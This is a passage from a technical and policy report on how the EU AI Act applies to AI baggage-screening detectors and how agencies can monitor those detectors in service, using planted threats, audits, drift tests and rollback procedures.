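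The EU AI Act's rule on systems that "continue to learn" clearly covers a detector that updates itself at the checkpoint. Whether it also covers a locked detector that engineers retrain once a year is less clear, because the Act does not define the phrase. Article 10 may matter more for periodic retraining. It requires developers to examine training, validation and test data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs, and to keep the data as free of errors as possible. Article 9 requires developers to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

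None of these articles applies directly to airport detectors. The Act lists Regulation 300/2008, the EU's basic law on aviation security, in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems under the laws in that section from most of the Act. But Article 102 amends Regulation 300/2008 to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including those in Articles 9, 10 and 15, when it adopts detailed rules on approving and using security equipment that contains AI.

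"Taken into account" is a weaker duty than compliance, and it falls on the Commission, not on scanner makers or airports. A maker will have to show how it controls feedback loops only if the Commission writes that into the aviation rules. However, Article 102 covers any AI system in security equipment, while the parallel amendments for road vehicles and ships cover only AI that serves as a safety component.

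The dates changed in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main deadlines for high-risk systems after delays to technical standards and national assessment arrangements. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. These dates now apply:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
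|---|---|
| Article 102, on aviation security equipment | 27 July 2026 |
| Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The 2028 date replaces 2 August 2027, which older guides still give. Article 15 still does not apply directly to airport detectors, because the exemption in Article 2(2) remains.

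The rules may differ for border detectors because Annex III includes AI that authorities use to detect people during border control. This could cover a detector that looks for people hidden in lorries, in which case Article 15 would apply to it directly from December 2027. A customs detector that looks only for drugs or cigarettes does not clearly match any use in Annex III.

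## Monitoring the detector in service

A release test measures how well a detector performs at the time of release. Afterwards, scanners wear out, passengers pack differently and new versions arrive, so an agency has to keep checking that the detector still finds threats. Most of the figures the agency can collect every day are not based on ground truth.

### Signals that need no search

The *alarm rate*, the share of bags that trigger an alarm, is the easiest measure to track but is almost useless for detecting missed threats. With 200 threats in a million bags, a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent removes only 20 alarms from a total of about 50,000, and chance alone moves that total by up to 430 either way.

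The *score distribution* covers every bag, including those below the alarm threshold. It can reveal a change before the alarm rate does, for example if typical scores for laptops rise gradually from 0.2 to 0.4. But missed threats are hard to detect this way because they get low scores, like most harmless bags.

*Image statistics* measure properties of the scans, such as brightness, noise, sharpness and mix of colours. They can reveal a failing X-ray tube, but not whether retraining has made the detector worse at recognising ceramic knives, because retraining doesn't change the images.

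An *override* is an officer's decision against the detector, either dismissing an alarm or ordering a search of a bag the detector did not flag. Override rates are hard to interpret unless officers record their reasons. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the projection system recorded only how many ordinary images officers rejected, without separating suspected threats from packing violations. There seem to be no published override rates from working checkpoints.

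When the detector and the officer both miss a threat, there is no alarm, override or search, so the bag looks the same as a harmless one in all four signals.

### When the figures improve and the detector gets worse

In this invented example, engineers retrain a detector on officers' decisions, including decisions to dismiss alarms for real threats. Its false alarm rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent, but its sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 per cent. The original version screens a million bags containing 200 threats, and the retrained version then screens another million, also containing 200 threats.

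Officers find 90 per cent of the threats that the detector flags and 10 per cent of those it misses. In each period, they also search 10,000 bags that raised no alarm. With fewer false alarms, they trust the detector more and follow 15 per cent of false alarms, up from 10 per cent.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarms | 50,170 | 30,154 |
| Alarms that officers dismiss | 89.7% | 84.6% |
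| Bags on which officer and detector agree | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| Searches after an alarm that find a threat | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Threats found | 164 | 148 |
| **Threats that get through (unknown to the agency)** | **36** | **52** |

A manager would see fewer alarms, fewer overrides and closer agreement between officers and the detector, with searches as productive as before. Agreement rises partly because training on officers' decisions makes the detector more likely to reproduce them, including their mistakes.

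The only bad sign is that the number of threats found fell from 164 to 148. A difference that large would occur by chance more than one time in three, and the manager could also attribute it to fewer people carrying weapons.

### Planted threats

Sending known threats through the checkpoint measures sensitivity directly. The bag goes through the real scanner, and both the detector and the officer check the image. One planted bag therefore tests both, provided the log records the detector's marks separately from the officer's decision. A staff member has to be ready to stop the bag if nobody finds the item.

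The number of trials depends on how large a fall the agency wants to detect. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of noticing it, at a two-sided 5 per cent level,

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false warnings and the 0.84 sets the power. For a fall in the detection rate from 90 to 80 per cent, the numerator is (0.588 + 0.336)², or 0.854. Dividing it by 0.01 shows that the test needs about 85 independent trials. The agency should investigate if the detector finds 71 or fewer of the 85.

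Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent takes about 85 trials for each type of threat, so ten types need 850. A fall from 90 to 85 per cent would take about 315 trials per type. The formula treats the original 90 per cent as exact. If that figure also comes from a sample, detecting the fall to 80 per cent takes the agency about 200 trials before the change and 200 after it.

An agency can keep a running score, called a cumulative sum chart, instead of waiting for a full batch. The score starts at zero, rises by 6 for each planted item the detector misses and falls by 1 for each item it finds, but never drops below zero. Staff investigate when the score reaches 26. If sensitivity has fallen to 80 per cent, that takes about 51 trials on average. If sensitivity is still 90 per cent, the score reaches 26 by chance about once in 560 trials. Testing in batches of 85 is slower but would give a false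 warning only about once in 2,000 trials.

The items used for monitoring, like the sealed test set, should stay out of the training data, so an agency that also plants threats for training needs a second set of items.

### What threat image projection tests

A projected image tests the detector only if the software inserts it before the detector runs. If the software adds a gun to the picture on the officer's screen after the detector has run, the detector never processes the gun, and the result measures only the officer's performance.

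An early American trial worked this way. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, set out tests for a CT scanner that showed officers only the checked bags that triggered an explosives alarm. The software inserted stored images of whole bags along with ready-made alarms, and the officer had to decide whether each alarm was real. The plan defined separate detection rates for the machine, the officer and the two combined. Because officers saw only bags with alarms, the combined rate was the product of the other two:

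system sensitivity = machine sensitivity × share of real alarms that the officer accepts

If the detector flags 90 per cent of threats and officers recognise 90 per cent of those it flags, together they find 81 per cent. If the detector's rate falls to 80 per cent, the combined rate falls to 72 per cent, but officers still score 90 per cent on projected threat images because every one of those images arrives with an alarm.

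To test the detector, the software has to add the threat to the scanner's raw data before the detector runs. Even then the detector might respond to flaws in the projection. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. Visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, appeared in 65 per cent of projections onto loose items in trays and 8 per cent of projections onto bags. An agency should therefore report results for trays and bags separately.

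To check for such flaws, Cormier and Fobes planned to insert false alarms as well as threats, and to compare how often officers called inserted and naturally occurring false alarms suspicious. A difference would suggest that officers could recognise an inserted image.

Projection is still useful for monitoring the officers who supply the labels. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per officer gave a reasonably reliable score, enough to compare groups. At the airport they studied, 2.9 per cent of bags had projections, so an officer would see 100 in about 3,450 bags. By the last half-year of the study, the required number had risen to 189, because most officers were finding nearly all the projections and their scores differed little. The researchers could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or had learned the images. They recommended replacing the easiest images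 when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent.

Every projection also needs a permanent tag, stored with the image in the database. At a projection rate of 2.9 per cent, a million bags would include 29,000 projected threats and 200 real ones. If 1 per cent of the projections lost their tags, 290 would enter training as real threats, outnumbering the genuine examples. The tag should identify the item, its position and whether the detector ran before or after the insertion. The tag also lets engineers leave projections out of alarm and override rates.

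The January 2020 text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), since superseded, required threat image projection systems to store each officer's responses for at least 12 months and to display a message when an attempted projection failed visibly. A retraining database should record those failures, since a partly projected gun is a bad training example of either a threat or a harmless bag.

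### Audited searches

Random searches provide ground truth about real passengers' bags, but they find few threats when threats are rare. For an item in 9 per cent of bags, like the prohibited farm goods in APHIS's samples, about 950 searches would yield 85 trials. For a threat found in one bag in 5,000, getting 85 trials would take 425,000 searches. Audited searches are therefore a practical way to monitor sensitivity only for common contraband. For rare weapons, they are more useful for measuring the false alarm rate and checking whether officers search thoroughly.

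The same European regulation required metal detectors ordered since January 2007 to be able to signal on an adjustable percentage of people who had *not* set off an alarm. An X-ray system could usefully select bags for audit in the same way, so that officers would not choose them.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many labels supplied by a model. Such methods generally estimate the error rate from the model's labels, then correct it by the average mistake found in the verified sample. At a checkpoint, 1,000 randomly searched bags would contain 0.2 threats on average, so the correction would usually be based on a sample with no threats. Planted threats could supply the missing cases, provided the calculation does not treat them as a random sample of passengers' bags.

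### What auditors found at US airports

TSA certified equipment before installing it, and officers then calibrated it regularly. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) concluded that neither step ensured that equipment still met its detection requirements at the airport.

In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security removed a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports and tested them in its laboratory. Some no longer met the required detection rate, the required false alarm rate or both, and one had a detection rate far below the requirement. The tests did not measure how X-ray detectors age. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and said they had tightened their controls. But TSA was not testing machines after installation, so GAO said it could not tell how well those controls worked.

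GAO also explained that calibration was not enough because a machine can pass even if its ability to detect explosives has declined. To calibrate a checked-baggage explosives scanner, an officer runs a kit of items with different densities through it and checks that they appear correctly on the monitor.

GAO recommended that TSA develop a process for checking equipment after installation and then carry it out. GAO has closed the first recommendation because TSA now has a policy that calls for reviews every two to three years. The second remains open and "partially addressed". In February 2026, TSA told GAO that it had run an image-quality test for body scanners and had a plan to measure how CT scanners degrade in use. GAO was still waiting to assess the results.

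TSA can't use live explosives or simulants to test equipment at airports, so it measures factors that detection depends on, such as image quality. This is a reasonable way to find a worn scanner, but it would not reveal a bad retraining round, because a detector can lose its ability to recognise a weapon while image quality remains good.

Someone has to show that the substitute test works, even for worn scanners. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) examined a field trial of a CT system for parcels in which TSA relied on the manufacturer's image-quality kit. TSA officials said the government's laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but laboratory officials told GAO that they did not certify test kits. GAO still lists its four recommendations as open, but last updated their status in February 2023.

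The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2020 that TSA did not monitor the detection rate of its body scanners after installing them. The inspector general suggested using test articles made in a TSA laboratory as an alternative to explosives, according to HSToday.

A more recent audit used undercover testers who tried to carry simulated weapons and explosives through checkpoints. The inspector general issued the classified report in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 named people, none of them in TSA's leadership, and that in March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for TSA to state whether it agreed with the recommendations. The tests covered whole checkpoints, so they do not measure any detector's performance separately, but no monitoring programme can work if the results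 don't reach the people who run the equipment.

### Drift tests and their false warnings

A drift test compares recent data with a reference period and warns when they differ by more than a set amount. Two common statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores. In an invented example, the alarm threshold is 0.5.

| Highest score in the bag | Reference month | Latest month |
|---|---:|---:|
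| Below 0.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 15% | 18% |
| Above 0.5 | 5% | 6% |

The *population stability index* adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bands. Here it comes to 0.009. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so the index would not trigger a warning, even though alarms have risen by a fifth.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, here 4 percentage points at a score of 0.1. With n bags in each month, the gap is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds about 1.36√(2/n). This limit is 6 points for 1,000 bags and 0.6 points for 100,000, so the 4-point gap would trigger a warning only in the larger sample. At a busy airport, almost any change in the weather would shift the scores enough to be statistically significant.

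Repeated testing adds false warnings. An agency that checks six statistics on 50 scanners every day at the 5 per cent level would get about 15 false warnings a day if nothing had changed. The true number could be higher, because bags from the same flight resemble one another and the usual formulas treat them as independent. The agency can set better limits by running the tests on a past year of data in which planted threats showed no loss of detection, and choosing limits that would have produced a manageable number of warnings.

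*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that tests on the data distribution work without labels but can correctly detect changes that do not affect performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to separate harmful changes from harmless ones by tracking disagreement between models. It proves that its method detects deterioration and resists false warnings under certain assumptions about how the data change. Officer feedback could defeat this approach. If officers had labelled ceramic knives as harmless in every model's training data, the models would agree on the wrong answer.

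Drift tests are best used to decide where to send planted threats next.

### Finding the cause

A sudden rise in alarms could come from a faulty scanner, a new mix of passengers or a bad update. The fastest way to check the update is to run the old and new versions on stored scans from before and after the change. If the old version raises alarms on 5 per cent of each set and the new version on 8 per cent of each, the update caused the rise. If both versions raise alarms on 5 per cent of the earlier scans and 8 per cent of the later ones, the incoming images have changed.

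The next task is to find out whether the scanner or the bags have changed. A fault usually affects one machine, while a change in passengers affects every lane that serves the same flights and often follows the timetable. Staff can scan a standard test piece and compare its image with an earlier one, then run the same packed bags through the suspect machine and its neighbour and compare the results. A poor image of the test piece suggests a scanner fault, but a good image does not show that the detector still finds threats.

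Replaying a few dozen stored scans each morning is another easy check. A locked model should mark the same scans in exactly the same way, so any difference means someone has changed the software, the settings or the model. This test bypasses the X-ray tube and sensors, so it can't detect wear in them.

The cause of a problem is harder to find when several things change at once. If the agency first releases a new version to a random half of the scanners, it can compare them with the other half. It also needs test results from before the release. In 2021 the inspector general found that Homeland Security had not assessed an upgrade to checkpoint CT scanners' detection software before TSA added it, according to HSToday. Without such an assessment, staff who later suspect a problem have no baseline for the upgraded machine.

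### Restoring an earlier version

An agency can go back to an earlier version only if it has kept everything it froze for that version's release test. It must also check that the earlier version still works with the scanner's current software. That version may not cover a recently added type of threat. The agency can use planted threats to test whether it performs better than the current version under present conditions.

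Restoring the earlier model does not correct the labels that officers produced while the bad version was running. In the example above, 52 threats entered the database as harmless during that period. Engineers should set aside every label collected since the release and run the earlier version on the stored scans. If the earlier version flagged every bag that the new one did and about 20,000 more, experts would need around 33 hours to review the extra images at six seconds each. Because the bags are gone, the experts can only give an opinion from the images, and they should leave doubtful ones unlabelled.

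The table sets out a first response to each signal. "Pause" means stopping the next retraining round while the current detector stays in use.

| Signal | Likely causes | Next check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate or image statistics change on one scanner | Wear, a fault or new settings | Scan the test piece; send the same bags through a neighbouring machine | Repair the scanner and set aside its recent data; keep the current model |
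| Alarm rate changes everywhere at a release | Bad update or wrong threshold | Run both versions on the same stored scans; send planted threats | Pause; restore the earlier model if the new one finds fewer threats |
| Alarm rate changes on certain routes or in certain seasons | New passenger mix | Compare with the same period last year; send planted threats | Continue if sensitivity is steady; add the new kinds of bag to the training data |
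| Alarms fall and agreement with officers rises | Fewer false alarms, or a detector that has learned officers' misses | Send at least 85 planted threats of each important type | Pause until the results arrive; if sensitivity has fallen, restore and relabel |
| Officers dismiss more alarms, but the alarm rate is steady | Lower trust, heavier workload or a new search policy | Have other officers reread dismissed alarms without seeing the marks; search those still in doubt | Pause the use of dismissals as labels; relabel the disputed images |
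| Detector finds fewer planted threats | Bad update, scanner fault or harder test items | Compare results by version, scanner and item; repeat with the earlier model | Pause; restore if the earlier model finds more of the same items |
| Officers' projection scores fall, but the detector's results on planted threats are steady | Tiredness, new staff or a harder image library | Check working hours and recent changes to the library | Keep the model; pause the use of affected officers' labels and relabel a sample |
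| Stored scans produce different marks | Unrecorded change to the software or model | Compare checksums with the approved version | Pause; restore the approved version and set aside labels since the change |
| Only a drift test gives a warning | Chance or a harmless change | Repeat on new data; send planted threats if the warning persists | Continue; no restoring or relabelling |
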